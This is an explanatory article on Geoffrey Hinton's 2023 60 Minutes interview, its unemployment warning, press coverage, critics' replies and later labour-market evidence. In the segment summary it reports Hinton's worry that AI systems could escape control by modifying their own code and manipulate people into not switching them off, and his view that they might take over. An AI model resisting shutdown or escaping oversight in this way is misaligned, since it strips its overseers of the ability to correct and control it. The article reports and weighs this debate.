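# Geoffrey Hinton on 60 Minutes, October 2023: the warning of a class of people "unemployed and not valued much"

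## Hinton and the 60 Minutes broadcast of 8 October 2023

On 8 October 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a British computer scientist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence (AI). When the correspondent, Scott Pelley, asked what the risks of AI were, Hinton named "a whole class of people who are unemployed and not valued much", since machines would be doing their old work. The warning is one sentence in a 13-minute segment. Most of the rest is about how AI systems learn, whether they understand what they write, and whether they might one day take over.

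*60 Minutes* is a weekly newsmagazine that CBS has broadcast since 1968. Fortune (2023) ranked it as the most-watched news programme in American prime time, and Bauder (2023), in *'60 Minutes' will air for 90 minutes in the fall*, put its average audience in the previous season at close to nine million. The Hinton edition drew slightly more. *Sunday TV Ratings 10/8/23* (2023), from The TV Ratings Guide, gives an updated figure of 9.68 million viewers, against an early count of 9.4 million in TVLine's *Ratings*. A football game that overran on CBS just beforehand had 23.13 million viewers and probably helped. Both *60 Minutes* counts are for the whole edition, so they don't show how many people saw Hinton. His segment was well placed, though, as CBS's own log, *Public Affairs Broadcasts* (2023), lists it first in an edition that ran from 7:35 to 9:05 in the evening.

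### Hinton before the broadcast

Hinton began working on neural networks as a graduate student at the University of Edinburgh in 1972, according to *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023). A neural network is software made of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. Few researchers then expected much of the idea. His doctoral supervisor advised him to drop it before it ruined his career, and Hinton estimated that it took about 50 years to work well.

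His nickname, "the Godfather of AI", comes partly from his research on back-propagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, as MIT Sloan explained in 2023. He and two students founded the company DNNresearch, which Google bought in 2013 for $44 million. He then worked part-time at Google for ten years while remaining an academic in Toronto. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. (Pelley dated the award to 2019, when the three men received it.) In 2024, a year after the broadcast, he also received a Nobel Prize in physics.

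Hinton's resignation from Google became public on 1 May 2023. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and added that the company had acted very responsibly. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduces the post. But in a 2025 Financial Times interview, summarised in Ma's *'Godfather of AI' says the technology will create massive unemployment* (2026), he denied having quit to speak out. He said it was time to retire because he was 75 and could no longer program as well as before. He told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75 but timed his exit so that he could speak freely to the New York Times on 1 May, which more or less reconciles the other two accounts.

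Hinton mainly wanted to talk about the danger of AI systems more intelligent than people. He had long thought computer models were weaker than the brain, but he had changed his mind. In March 2023 he told CBS that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less. He talked less about jobs, but he raised the subject from the start. In the May interview, he told the New York Times that AI "takes away the drudge work" and "might take away more than that".

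### The segment, from the opening to the riddle

Anyone who looks up the interview on CBS's website today will find a later text. CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023, updated 2024) is the script of a repeat, which CBS's *Season 56 Episode Guide* dates to 16 June 2024. Hinton is 76 in it, and Pelley refers to what the programme "first reported last year". In the captions of the original, such as Amara's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton*, he is 75 and has "recently retired". The differences are of this kind throughout. For the exchange on risks, the machine-made captions in Coconote's *Exploring AI with Jeffrey Hinton* match the 2024 text except for a false start that the software dropped. (They are not flawless: they turn "malevolent" into "benevolent" elsewhere.)

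Pelley opened by asking whether humanity knows what it is doing, and Hinton said "No." He then said that AI systems understand, are intelligent, and have experiences of their own in the same sense as people do. He did not call them conscious, because he thought they probably had little self-awareness yet, but he expected that to come in time.

Pelley illustrated how the systems learn with footage of football-playing robots at Google's laboratory in London, a project Hinton had no part in. The engineers had told the robots to score and left them to work out how. Pelley said that when a robot scored, a message went back through the layers of the network that this pathway was right, and the connections along it grew stronger; after a failure, they grew weaker.

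That is a fair sketch, but it leaves out the arithmetic. In back-propagation, the computer runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, and works backwards layer by layer to find how much each connection contributed. If *w* is the strength of one connection and *E* is the error, the new strength is *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*. Here ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error rises as *w* rises, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. This update weakens connections that were increasing the error and strengthens those that were reducing it. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained to predict the next word of a text, and the error is large when the network gave a low probability to the actual next word.

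Hinton thought such systems might already be better at learning than the human mind. He said the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the human brain, yet the chatbot "knows far more than you do". He reasoned that if a hundredth of the connections hold more knowledge, the machine must have a much better way of getting knowledge into them. It is hard to dispute that the chatbot knows more, if knowledge means facts one can recite. His inference about learning is weaker, because a chatbot trains on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of it. The comparison supports the claim that neural networks store a great deal per connection, but whether they learn better depends on whether one measures learning against the number of connections or the amount of data.

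Hinton also said that nobody fully understands how the knowledge gets stored. When Pelley objected that people had designed these systems, Hinton disagreed. He said people had designed only the learning algorithm, which he likened to designing the principle of evolution. When the algorithm is applied to data, he said, it produces complicated networks that do things well, but their makers can't explain exactly why.

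The interview then turned to loss of control, the possibility that AI systems more capable than people act against human wishes and nobody can stop them. Pelley asked about systems that write and run their own computer code. Hinton called that a serious worry, since a system might escape control by modifying itself. In his view, turning such systems off may not be a solution because they will be able to manipulate people, having learned from every novel ever written and "all the books by Machiavelli". Somebody has to be willing to turn the system off, and a persuasive enough machine could talk that person out of it.

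The broadcast spent a few minutes on Hinton's family, including his ancestor the logician George Boole and his father, a domineering authority on beetles, and on a short story by Google's chatbot Bard. Pelley then raised the common objection that chatbots merely predict the next likely word. Hinton agreed that they do, but argued that to predict it really accurately "you have to understand the sentences", so it makes no sense to call a system unintelligent because it only predicts words.

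Hinton explained the argument more fully in his conversation with Zhao two years later. Old autocomplete software stored a table of how often phrases occur, so it could predict "chips" after "fish and". Such a table doesn't help with a question nobody has asked before. To predict even the first word of a good answer, he argued, a system has to understand the question. The argument depends on what "understand" means. If it means whatever internal processing makes such predictions possible, Hinton is right almost by definition. Someone who means more by the word will want a separate test and some assurance that the system hasn't found a shortcut.

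Hinton had brought a riddle to test GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and he typed it in. In the riddle, the rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. He wants all the rooms to be white in two years' time and asks what he should do. The white rooms need nothing, and the blue rooms need painting because they won't change by themselves. The yellow rooms are the tricky part, because they are the wrong colour today but will have turned white with a year to spare. Seeing this requires comparing the two periods and applying a fact about paint to a future goal.

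GPT-4 correctly answered that the blue rooms should be repainted and the yellow ones left as they were. The answer began to appear after one second. It also included a point Hinton had not asked about, that painting the yellow rooms white would waste resources and the colour might end up slightly off as the yellow faded. "I didn't even think of that!" said Hinton. Asked whether GPT-4 understands, he said it "definitely" does.

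Pelley introduced the riddle with the words "To prove it", but a single riddle can't prove the point. A correct answer to a new problem, with a sensible extra consideration, is evidence against the idea that the model only repeats stock phrases. It doesn't show how often the model would fail on similar problems, which researchers disagreed about. Two months earlier, in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) had praised GPT-4 as a real improvement on its predecessor but argued from 21 varied problems that it could not reason. Hinton was more moderate about reasoning than about understanding. In June he had said that language models still couldn't match people at reasoning, and on *60 Minutes* he forecast that in five years, by about October 2028, they "may well be able to reason better than us".

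### The exchange on risks

Pelley's narration then turned to the consequences, and Hinton began with the benefits. He named health care as the obvious area. He said AI was already comparable with radiologists at understanding medical images (a milder claim than his 2016 advice to stop training radiologists) and was already designing drugs. He said he liked this area, where AI was "almost entirely" going to do good.

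When Pelley asked, "The risks are what?", Hinton warned of a class of people "unemployed and not valued much". He gave no date, number or probability, and he didn't say which workers he had in mind or whether new jobs might replace the old ones. He said the work "is now done by machines", although he was presumably describing something still to come. He was warning about the loss of social standing as well as the loss of work, since people can be unemployed and still be valued by their society.

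CBS aired no follow-up question about any of this. The segment cut to Pelley's narration, in which he listed fake news, accidental bias in policing and employment, and autonomous robots on the battlefield as "other immediate risks" that worried Hinton. Of the four immediate risks in the programme, viewers heard Hinton himself discuss only unemployment. Pelley chose the word "immediate", and by saying "other" he applied it to unemployment too, though Hinton had said nothing on air about when unemployment would arrive.

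Pelley next asked about "a path forward that ensures safety". Hinton said he couldn't see one that guaranteed it. He said people normally get it wrong the first time they deal with something totally novel, and with AI "we can't afford to get it wrong". When Pelley asked why, he answered, "Well, because they might take over." Pelley pressed him on this, though he hadn't on jobs, and Hinton hedged each time. He called a takeover "a possibility" and said, "I'm not saying it will happen." He said it would be great if people could stop the machines from ever wanting to take over, but it wasn't clear that they could. CBS used this part of the interview for the title of its online video, *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly* (2023).

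Pelley said in narration that Hinton wanted experiments to understand AI, government regulation, and a world treaty to ban military robots. None of these deals specifically with unemployment. Pelley also reported that Hinton had no regrets, because of AI's potential for good, although press coverage in May had described him as regretting his life's work. Hinton spoke last, saying that humanity might look back on this as a turning point and that "we just don't know" what will happen next.

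### The longer list from June, and CBS's companion article

The narrated list was a shortened version of one Hinton had already given in public. He named six harms at the Collision technology conference in Toronto on 28 June 2023. CTV News and Hall's *Six Areas of Concern from the 'Godfather of AI'* (2023) both list them.

| Harm named at Collision, June 2023 | Treatment on *60 Minutes*, October 2023 |
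|---|---|
| Joblessness | Hinton's own words, one sentence |
| Fake news | Pelley's narration |
| Bias and discrimination | Pelley's narration, which specified employment and policing |
| Battle robots | Pelley's narration, in the list of risks and again in the call for a treaty |
| Echo chambers | Absent |
| Existential risk | Hinton's own words, in the exchange about a takeover |

Hinton said much more about jobs in the June talk, largely because the interviewer, Nick Thompson of The Atlantic, pushed back. Thompson pointed out that some economists argue technology changes jobs over time and doesn't eliminate them. Hinton replied that superintelligence would be unprecedented. He thought it would also be new if chatbots replaced only the white-collar jobs that consist of producing text. "I'm not sure how they can confidently predict" that new jobs will match the lost ones, he said, according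 to the University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*. In June, then, he defended doubt about a confident forecast of enough new jobs, which is a weaker position than forecasting mass unemployment.

Hinton advised young people to consider plumbing, because he expected work that needs adaptability and physical skill to survive AI for a long time. The Logic reported him saying that "socialism" could fix joblessness in general. Unlike the *60 Minutes* segment, CTV News included a contrasting view from Anil Verma, an expert on industrial relations at the University of Toronto. Verma expected employers to use AI more for individual tasks than for entire jobs, and to adopt it gradually enough for workers to adapt.

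A companion article on the CBS News website, *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, includes some of what the broadcast left out about jobs. It reported that Hinton expected AI to raise productivity and efficiency, but worried that many people could lose their jobs and that "there may not be enough jobs to replace those that are lost". The quoted words are the writer's paraphrase, not Hinton's own. The paraphrase is probably faithful, because it agrees with what he had said in Toronto and the writer seems to have had more of the interview than the 13 minutes that aired. The article quotes at least one remark that was not in the broadcast, that people should feel "quite a lot of awe" and "a little tiny bit of dread".

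## How the interview was reported and criticised, 2023 to 2025

### What the press took from it

Journalists who covered the interview usually led with an AI takeover, and few focused on unemployment. DailyAI's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ fears AI could take over humanity* (2023) appeared two days after the broadcast and opened with the fear that AI "could soon take over humanity", though Hinton had given no date for that. BGR's *‘Godfather of AI’ says that AI could take over* (2023) followed a day later. OutKick's *Godfather of Artificial Intelligence Warns Humans To Stop Messing With Killer Robots* led with killer robots, and *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* (2023), from U of T News at Hinton's university, led with his closing remark. None of the four articles mentions the job warning.

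Fox News opened its report with a reference to "The Terminator" and raised the subject of jobs only through an outside commentator, Christopher Alexander of Pioneer Development Group. Alexander told Fox that AI doing routine work would be "the first shockwave", with large numbers of people "no longer employable". Fox noted that Alexander and Hinton shared this worry, but it quoted Hinton only on intelligence, safety and control.

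Three other outlets repeated the warning. Tech Newsday's *Hinton reveals complex realities of AI* (2023) listed job displacement alongside autonomous weapons and fake news, which is close to what CBS had broadcast. The Daily Mail's *Geoffrey Hinton, dubbed the 'Godfather of AI,' warns technology will be smarter* covered it in a single phrase, "a boom in unemployment", and Fortune in a single sentence.

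Several writers also got the timing wrong. Hinton's only dated forecast on air was that AI might reason better than people in five years. BGR reported this as AI escaping control and taking over "in just five years". The Daily Mail applied the same forecast to killer robots, fake news and unemployment, and said Hinton believes AI "will ultimately destroy humanity", although he said of a takeover on air, "I'm not saying it will happen."

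Some of the misquotations matter too. Hinton said that, for the first time, people "may have things more intelligent than us". Fox and DailyAI dropped the "may". They and the Daily Mail also garbled his last answer in exactly the same way, so they probably relied on one faulty transcription (Fox credits a report from Yahoo News). OutKick quoted him as saying that people get things wrong the first time they deal with something "totally normal", when he had said "totally novel".

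The Fortune article of 10 October, Hogg's (2023) *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*, gave the job warning more weight than other coverage did. It led with manipulation but said further down that Hinton's "biggest worry about AI right now" was the labour market. Hinton gave no such ranking on air. The idea may have come from the fact that he named unemployment first when Pelley asked about risks, and that Pelley's narration called it immediate. Hogg also left out "not valued much", so the article did not convey that people would lose standing as well as work.

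Hogg then placed Hinton's worry about military uses of AI "in the longer run", although Pelley had listed battlefield robots among the immediate risks. According to Hogg, Hinton "helped build" Google's chatbot Bard, but CBS News credits him only with research that led to chatbots like it. Hogg also described a statement that Hinton signed in May 2023 as a call for urgent regulation. In the 22-word statement, which the article quotes in full, the signatories call for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but don't mention regulation.

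### Gary Marcus's objections and Stephen Downes's replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had been arguing with Hinton for thirty years, wished the programme had acknowledged another side. He typed his own remarks into the transcript as though he had been in the room, adding "Again no answers" where the transcript had no reply from Hinton. Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, then added his own remarks to Marcus's piece, mostly defending Hinton, in *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*

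Marcus and Downes disagreed most about whether chatbots understand what they write. Marcus said they do not, and gave examples of their failures. One had just invented a 220–215 vote that made Liz Cheney Speaker of the House. Chatbots could also learn that Tom Cruise is Mary Pfeiffer's son and still fail to infer that she is his mother. Downes replied that people make mistakes too, and that his cat understands many things without reasoning very well.

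This answers part of the objection. If a cat can understand things, then understanding doesn't require flexible reasoning, and a list of errors can't rule it out. But the family example is more than an ordinary slip, because someone who knows that Tom is Mary's son but can't say who Tom's mother is has arguably not grasped what "son" means. Hinton's own reply to Marcus was much like Downes's. Marcus's *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument* transcribes a talk, apparently given in Toronto in October, in which Hinton named him and said that people confabulate "all the time".

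Marcus also rejected Hinton's argument that predicting the next word requires understanding. With a large enough database, he wrote, a program could do "a half decent job" by finding the most similar sentence and copying what came next. He added that he could do the same with Ancient Greek without understanding any of it. Downes correctly objected that language models don't work like this, but Marcus had already conceded that they aren't just looking things up. Downes did not answer Marcus's logical point that good prediction doesn't necessarily imply understanding. However, Hinton's claim was about predicting "really accurately", and a program that does a half-decent job is not a counterexample to that.

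Marcus thought Hinton contradicted himself by saying that AI systems have experiences "in the same sense as people do" but probably aren't conscious. Downes suggested that a fly isn't conscious but has experiences the way a person does, through activity in a network of neurons. Read that way, Hinton's claim isn't contradictory, but it is far less striking than it sounded on television. It isn't known whether Hinton meant it that way, because Pelley didn't ask.

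Marcus complained that the programme showed GPT-4 solving the house-painting riddle but none of the reasoning failures that researchers such as Yejin Choi and Melanie Mitchell had documented. He called this confirmation bias. Downes replied that it was remarkable that the systems "get anything right", and that people still called Garry Kasparov intelligent when he made mistakes at chess. This doesn't answer Marcus's objection. Kasparov's admirers had seen his record, including his losses, but viewers of *60 Minutes* saw one riddle and couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would solve most others like it or very few.

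Downes was more convincing about the story that had left Pelley speechless. CBS had asked Bard for a story based on the words "For sale. Baby shoes. Never worn." Marcus was "floored" that Pelley hadn't checked whether the story was original, since the six words are a famous very short story sometimes attributed to Hemingway. He called Bard's story parroting and theft of intellectual property. Downes pointed out that the six words were the prompt and that Bard wrote its story in response, so Marcus seems to have misread the scene. A narrower complaint is still reasonable, because Bard's training text very likely included other people's elaborations of such a famous line. Neither man checked whether Bard had borrowed from one.

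Marcus criticised Pelley as much as Hinton over radiology. Hinton had advised in 2016 that people stop training radiologists, and Marcus put the number replaced by machines since then at zero. When Hinton praised AI's reading of medical images, Marcus urged Pelley to "hold him to account". Downes did not defend Pelley's silence, but replied that nobody understands the economics of American health care, and quoted a passage reporting that the US drug regulator had cleared almost 400 radiology algorithms by January 2023. Those clearances are evidence that hospitals could buy the tools, but not that the tools had replaced anyone, as Hinton had forecast they would.

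The omission matters for the job warning because radiology was a case where Hinton had named an occupation and enough time had passed to check his prediction. A question about it would have led naturally into his next answer, about people whose work "is now done by machines". Marcus responded to that answer with "100% agree" and gave no reasons. He added cybercrime as a further risk and stressed that automated fake news could manipulate markets and elections. Downes took up only these additions, calling them easy predictions because people already do such things on a massive scale. So the most detailed published argument about the interview contains almost nothing about unemployment. Marcus's agreement carries some weight because he disputed so much else that Hinton said, but without an argument it adds no evidence for the warning.

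The two critics also had similar views on loss of control. Marcus worried more about people deliberately misusing AI than about machines wanting to take over, though he agreed with Hinton that nobody can fully rule out a takeover. Downes also didn't expect a takeover and was more concerned about bad actors.

### The quarrel with Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun

At the end of October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, started a public dispute over whether AI could cause human extinction. According to *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are lying about the risks*, Ng told The Australian Financial Review that large technology firms were promoting the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" because they wanted governments to impose tough rules. He said some of them would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt.

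Hinton replied on X that Ng was alleging a conspiracy. He said this didn't fit the fact that he had left Google "so that I could speak freely about the existential threat". SiliconANGLE (2023) reported the reply on 31 October, along with one from Elon Musk, who said the danger came from supercomputers costing billions, not from "some startup in a garage".

Hinton's departure suggests that at least one prominent believer in the risk wasn't protecting a large company, though it is a weaker example than it looked at the time, because he later denied that he had quit in order to speak out. It also has little bearing on Ng's charge, which was about what the companies wanted, since a company can exploit a fear that other people sincerely hold.

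LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and Hinton's fellow Turing Award winner, sided with Ng, Business Insider reported. He went further by accusing the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying", DailyAI reported. This was a change from the previous year, when, according to VentureBeat, he and Hinton had both pushed back against Marcus and others who thought deep learning had "hit a wall".

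The argument resumed in November. Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again* quotes a post in which Hinton wrote that LeCun, by treating the risk of a takeover as tiny, was giving almost no weight to "many other equally qualified experts". Suppose one expert puts the risk at 20% and an equally credible one puts it at 0.01%. If they gave each other's estimates equal weight, both would arrive at an average of about 10%. That would halve the pessimist's estimate but multiply the optimist's by a thousand, so disagreement among experts is a much bigger problem for anyone who is confident that the risk is negligible. This reasoning works only if the two opinions deserve equal trust, which can't be settled by counting qualified people.

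Marcus, in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, thought the late-November round of the debate was about whether deep learning understands anything and how governments should regulate AI. He sided with LeCun on understanding, because he thought Hinton had "just an intuition" and no real argument. But on risk, he thought LeCun had no plausible argument, only a hope that everything would turn out all right. His overall winner was the physicist Max Tegmark, for his writing about regulation.

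None of these accounts presents the quarrel as a response to *60 Minutes*. Ng's newspaper interview started it. BGR came closest to connecting the quarrel with the broadcast when its report on the programme mentioned that another "godfather" of AI, presumably LeCun, had called warnings about AI replacing humanity "preposterously ridiculous", but that remark was in print before Ng spoke.

### Repeats and later quotation

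When CBS repeated the segment in June 2024, it kept the job warning in the script. However, the CBS page for the repeat reuses the original video's "might take over" title, and its description says that there is no guaranteed path to safety. The description of a later upload in the programme's archive series, CBS News' *Geoffrey Hinton*, also includes the line about safety. Both videos contain the sentence about unemployment, but neither page indicates this.

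Hinton's Nobel Prize in October 2024 brought the interview back into the news. On 10 October, a year to the day after Hogg's article, Fortune published a profile that quoted Hinton's admission on *60 Minutes* that he couldn't see a path that guaranteed safety, and his prediction that AI systems would learn from novels and Machiavelli how to manipulate people. Fortune had previously called jobs his biggest worry, but the profile didn't mention them. It was about a scientist alarmed by his own discovery, and a warning about the labour market would have fitted that story less well.

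Unemployment did become the headline in September 2025, but the source was a new interview. Fortune (2025) reported that Hinton had told the Financial Times that rich people would use AI to replace workers, creating "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits". He had called unemployment a risk on *60 Minutes*, but now he introduced it as "what's actually going to happen" and said who would gain from it.

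## The unemployment warning against the evidence up to December 2026

Hinton's sentence about unemployment combines four claims: machines can do the work, employers use them instead of people, the people they replace find no other work, and society values people less when they have none. Each claim depends on the ones before it, so the warning fails if any of them is false. The first looks much stronger than it did in 2023. The others are harder to judge, partly because good studies of the labour market disagree and partly because an economy can look healthy while one group does badly.

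### What the machines can do

On 60 Minutes, Hinton said that within five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us". When Thompson had asked him in June 2023 whether people could do anything that a large language model never would, Hinton said "No" and added that people are "just a big neural net", according to CTV News.

The forecast has nearly two years left, but in mathematics it has largely come true. In 2023 people could still reasonably argue about whether GPT-4 reasoned at all. In July 2025 experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and AI has since solved research problems that professional mathematicians had left unsolved.

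Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though, because a computer can check a proof, and a system can try many ideas and keep the one that works. The job warning depends on the broader claim that machines can do ordinary paid work. Hinton's favourite example is his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. He told the podcaster Steven Bartlett in June 2025 that each letter used to take her 25 minutes and now takes five, because a chatbot drafts the reply and she checks it (transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI*, 2025).

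That is a saving of 80%, far above the average time saving of 3% that Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found for chatbots in Danish workplaces in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 3% figure is probably out of date. But it is still a reason not to generalise from the niece, whose job consists almost entirely of something chatbots do well.

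### Radiology, and why a task is not a job

In 2016 Hinton made a forecast precise enough to test whether employers would replace people with machines. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years (quoted from the New York Times in The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*). *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he allowed ten years at most and compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down.

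Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez. Their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025, and employers were advertising 7,469 posts in May 2026. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room in 2016, cites a record 1,208 American residency positions in 2025.

Radiologists' pay is better evidence of demand for them than their number is. Training places limit how many radiologists there can be, so demand could fall for years without the number falling. A fall in demand ought to hold wages down, but wages went up.

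Hinton conceded part of this in 2025, when he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He went further in a June 2026 interview, transcribed as *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), calling his forecast "a bad prediction" and giving two reasons. He said he didn't know what radiologists do, because he had based his idea of the job on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. He also said that health care is "elastic", so doctors order more scans when reading them gets cheaper.

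The effect on jobs depends on how much demand responds to price. Suppose AI lets each worker produce *k* times as much and the price falls in proportion. Suppose demand has elasticity *ε*, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by about *ε*%. The quantity sold then grows by a factor of *k* to the power *ε*. Since each worker produces *k* times as much, the number of workers changes by a factor of *k* to the power (*ε* − 1). For Hinton's niece, *k* = 5. If demand doesn't respond to price (*ε* = 0), the health service needs one letter-writer where it had five. If *ε* = 1, everyone keeps their job, which is roughly how Hinton described medicine to Bartlett, with people getting five times as much health care for the same price. If *ε* is above 1, employers hire more people.

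The value of *k* for a whole job is also usually much lower than the speed-up on one task. If a radiologist spends half the day reading scans, and AI makes the reading five times faster, the day's work still takes 60% as long as before, so *k* is about 1.7. Radiologists spend the rest of the day consulting other doctors, monitoring patients and, in some cases, performing procedures. Herpfer argues that doctors spend the time they save on these other tasks, and that a job disappears only when AI can do all of it.

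Radiology is a good counterexample to the idea that automating a task eliminates the occupation. I would be careful about extending it to other occupations, because radiologists have protections that most workers lack.

Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, and it is still unsettled who is responsible when a machine misses a diagnosis. Demand for scans was also rising for reasons unrelated to AI, since Americans have grown older and more of them have insurance. Receptionists have no similar rule or growth in demand to protect their jobs.

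Hinton still thinks he was mainly early. He expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, while radiologists do other things. When the interviewer asked whether there would be more or fewer radiologists, he said he didn't know. He was much surer about call centres, where he thinks demand is "not so elastic" and AI "will replace all of them". The interviewer objected that companies using AI for simple requests now let their staff spend longer on difficult calls. Both could be right for a while, because people don't ring to complain about a bill more often when calls are cheap to answer, but a company may still find the longer conversations worth paying for.

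### Whether the displaced find other work

In June 2023 Hinton doubted that enough new jobs would appear, and recommended plumbing. Two years later he gave Bartlett the same advice and argued for it more fully. Cash machines didn't put most bank tellers out of work, he said, because the tellers moved on to more interesting tasks. He thinks AI is more like the machines that ended ditch-digging as a job. Displaced labourers could move to mental work, but if AI can do all the routine thinking as well, he asked, "what new jobs is it going to create?"

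So far the American figures don't show mass unemployment. Earlier in 2026 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was removing about 11,000 net jobs a month in the industries it affects most, such as marketing and graphic design, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs*. That was down from roughly 16,000 in a previous estimate. The lower figure comes to some 130,000 jobs a year in a workforce of more than 160 million. Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace about 15 million American workers, or 9%, over the next decade. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the monthly one subtracts jobs gained, and many displaced workers would find other work.

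Companies' announcements are a poor guide to how many people AI has replaced. A firm may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning AI when it did cause the cuts. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon's chief executive attributed the 14,000 layoffs the company announced in 2025 to "culture". Months earlier, he had predicted that AI would shrink the corporate workforce. Companies also don't announce the jobs they decide not to fill.

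The overall unemployment rate can also miss serious harm to some workers. The official American rate counts people who have no job and have looked for one in the past four weeks. A graduate who gives up looking is no longer counted as unemployed, and one who wanted to be a programmer but works in a bar counts as employed. Job losses in a small group also have little effect on the rate. If young people in the affected occupations made up 2% of the workforce and a fifth of them lost their jobs, the rate would rise by only 0.4 percentage points, even if none of them found other work.

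Something like what Hinton warned of may be happening. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of American workers up to June 2026, to compare occupations exposed to AI, where it can already do many of the tasks, with less exposed ones. It found no widespread displacement across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the gap among the young had widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

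The 19% is relative to employment in less exposed occupations. If employment fell by 11% in exposed occupations and grew by 10% elsewhere, the gap would be 19%, but far fewer than 19% of the young workers would have been affected. Many of those affected may never have been hired.

Critics have proposed other causes. Interest rates rose sharply around the time ChatGPT appeared, and *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, a paper from January 2026, evidently argues what its title says. If the decline did start earlier, chatbots can't have started it, though they might have made it worse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect employment overall but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately.

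In Denmark, by contrast, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that adopting chatbots had effects close to zero on earnings and recorded hours, both for individual workers and for whole workplaces. The study linked large surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours, then compared how outcomes changed for adopters and non-adopters, a method called difference-in-differences. Its near-zero estimates came even though most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbot initiatives and workers reported productivity benefits and new AI-related tasks. A revised abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* rules out effects larger than 2% two years after adoption, a slightly looser limit than the 1% in the 2025 version.

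The Danish result covers workplaces as well as the pay of people who already have jobs, and it holds for early-career jobs, so the American study's focus on young people's jobs doesn't fully explain why the two results differ. The American study compares occupations, while the Danish one compares adopters with non-adopters. If firms everywhere cut junior hiring in anticipation of AI, only the American method would detect it. The American data also run to mid-2026, when AI could do much more. The two labour markets may also differ.

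Other evidence is also patchy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. It also cites British research in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors. Hinton had said to watch jobs that consist of producing text, and he seems to have been right about the direction of change. The evidence so far best supports a narrower version of his "whole class of people", namely young people who struggle to get a first job in certain occupations.

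### Basic income, dignity and the unemployed who retire

In the broadcast, Hinton warned of people "not valued much", an idea he later used in two senses, one of which was the price of labour. He told Bartlett that mundane intellectual labour is becoming like strong muscles, "not worth much anymore". He expected the people AI replaces to be worse off and the companies that supply and use it to be much better off, although higher productivity would benefit everyone in a society that shared things fairly.

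A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would address the lost income. According to TechSpot, Hinton told the BBC in May 2024 that he had recommended one when people in Downing Street consulted him. By June 2025 he was calling it "a good start" that would stop people starving. But he added that "for a lot of people, their dignity is tied up with their job", and that paying them the same money to sit around would hurt that dignity.

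Unemployed people tend to be less satisfied with life than employed people, which could be due to lost income, empty days or lost standing. Lost standing is the other sense of "not valued", and retirement offers a way to test its effect separately. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used German data that follow the same people from year to year to see what happens when long-term unemployed people retire. They have no job before or after, and their daily lives need not change much, but society no longer expects them to work. Their life satisfaction rose substantially, while that of people who retired from a job hardly changed on average.

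The result supports Hinton's suspicion that money isn't the whole problem, but it complicates what he said about dignity. If people needed a job to respect themselves, moving from one kind of joblessness to another shouldn't have helped, but it did. The damage seems to come largely from failing to do what others expect. A basic income might therefore do more for dignity than Hinton allows if those expectations also changed, but very little if everyone still regarded the recipients as unemployed.

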